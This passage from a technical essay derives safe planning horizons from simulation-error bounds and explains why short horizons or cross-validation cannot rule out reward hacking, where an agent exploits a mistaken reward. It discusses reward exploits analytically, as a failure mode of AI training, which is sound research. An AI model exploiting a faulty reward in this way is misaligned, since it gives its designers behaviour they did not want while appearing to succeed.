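With a tolerance of $\varepsilon=1$ and a model error of 0.01, the safe horizon is $(2+\sqrt{400})/2 = 11$. With a model error of 0.25, it is $(2+\sqrt{16})/2 = 3$. A less accurate simulator requires a shorter horizon because its mistakes accumulate.

The proof starts from a bound by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, on how badly a simulator can misjudge a single policy. At each step, the simulator and the real environment keep at least a share $1-\delta$ of whatever probability they still had in common, so after $t$ steps they share at least $(1-\delta)^t$. In the worst case, the rest earns a reward of 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. Adding up the discounted differences gives a maximum error of

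$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

where $h$ now stands for the effective horizon. An older version of the bound let the errors grow without limit. For $h=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, it allows an error of 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr's version gives about 83.

If the simulator and the real environment ranked two policies in opposite orders, each by more than $\varepsilon$, the simulator's errors on the two policies would add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. This is impossible if $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the safe horizon.

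These horizons come from discounting, so an effective horizon of 11 isn't the same as $k=11$. For a sharp cutoff after $k$ rewards, summing the same worst-case differences without discounting gives safe horizons of 14 and 3 for the two examples.

The idea that a worse model calls for a shorter horizon is older. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate the rules of their environment from limited data. They found that an agent can do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one its designers use to judge it. They attribute this to overfitting. With a longer horizon, the agent has more policies to choose from, and so more ways to mistake accidents in the data for real patterns.

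They show this by counting how many policies could be optimal if the reward is fixed but the environment can respond to actions in any way. With 10 states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies. At $\gamma=0$, only one can be optimal if no two actions tie for the best immediate reward. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, at least 256 can be, unless the agent can get the highest reward in every state. In tests on 1,000 random environments of this size, the best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average stayed well below the 0.99 they used for evaluation.

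### Why the result doesn't carry over to reward hacking

It would be convenient to put the faults of a reward function into the same formula and read off a safe $k$. The trouble is that Theorem 2 assumes there are no such faults. Lobel and Parr's full bound also includes a reward error $\rho$, the largest difference between the two versions' rewards for the same behaviour at a single step:

$$B = h - \frac{(1-\rho)\,h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

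With a one-step horizon ($h=1$), the bound reduces to $B=\rho$. Errors about transitions drop out because the agent never gets credit for anything that happens in later states, but errors in the reward remain in full. This is the familiar limitation of myopic training, which doesn't rule out single-step exploits because they need only a mistaken reward.

The bound gets looser as the horizon grows, but for serious exploits it is useless at any horizon. If an exploit earns the full reward of 1 for behaviour that deserves 0, then $\rho=1$ and $B=h$, which is the most that any policy could earn. A tolerance of 1 would then allow only a one-step horizon, where no mistake could exceed that tolerance anyway. The bound also doesn't depend on how many steps an exploit takes to set up, which is the only property that a limit on $k$ can use.

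Even a perfect simulator wouldn't help when the error is in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample in which the reward favors one action while the designers want another, regardless of the state. The agent learns the wrong action no matter how the environment responds.

Jiang and colleagues' counting result has the same restriction. There is a single optimal policy at $\gamma=0$ only because the reward is fixed and known. They note that if the reward could also vary, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor.

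They also show that an agent's designers can choose the discount factor by cross-validation, fitting the model to one part of the data and testing the resulting policy on another. In their experiments this came close to the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data. It works because chance patterns in one part of the data usually don't recur in the other. But cross-validation doesn't catch an exploit, which scores just as well on the second part as on the first because both contain the same fault in the reward. To choose $k$ this way, designers would need a more trustworthy reward for the test than for training, like the good tests that the agents in Test-driven Development never saw.
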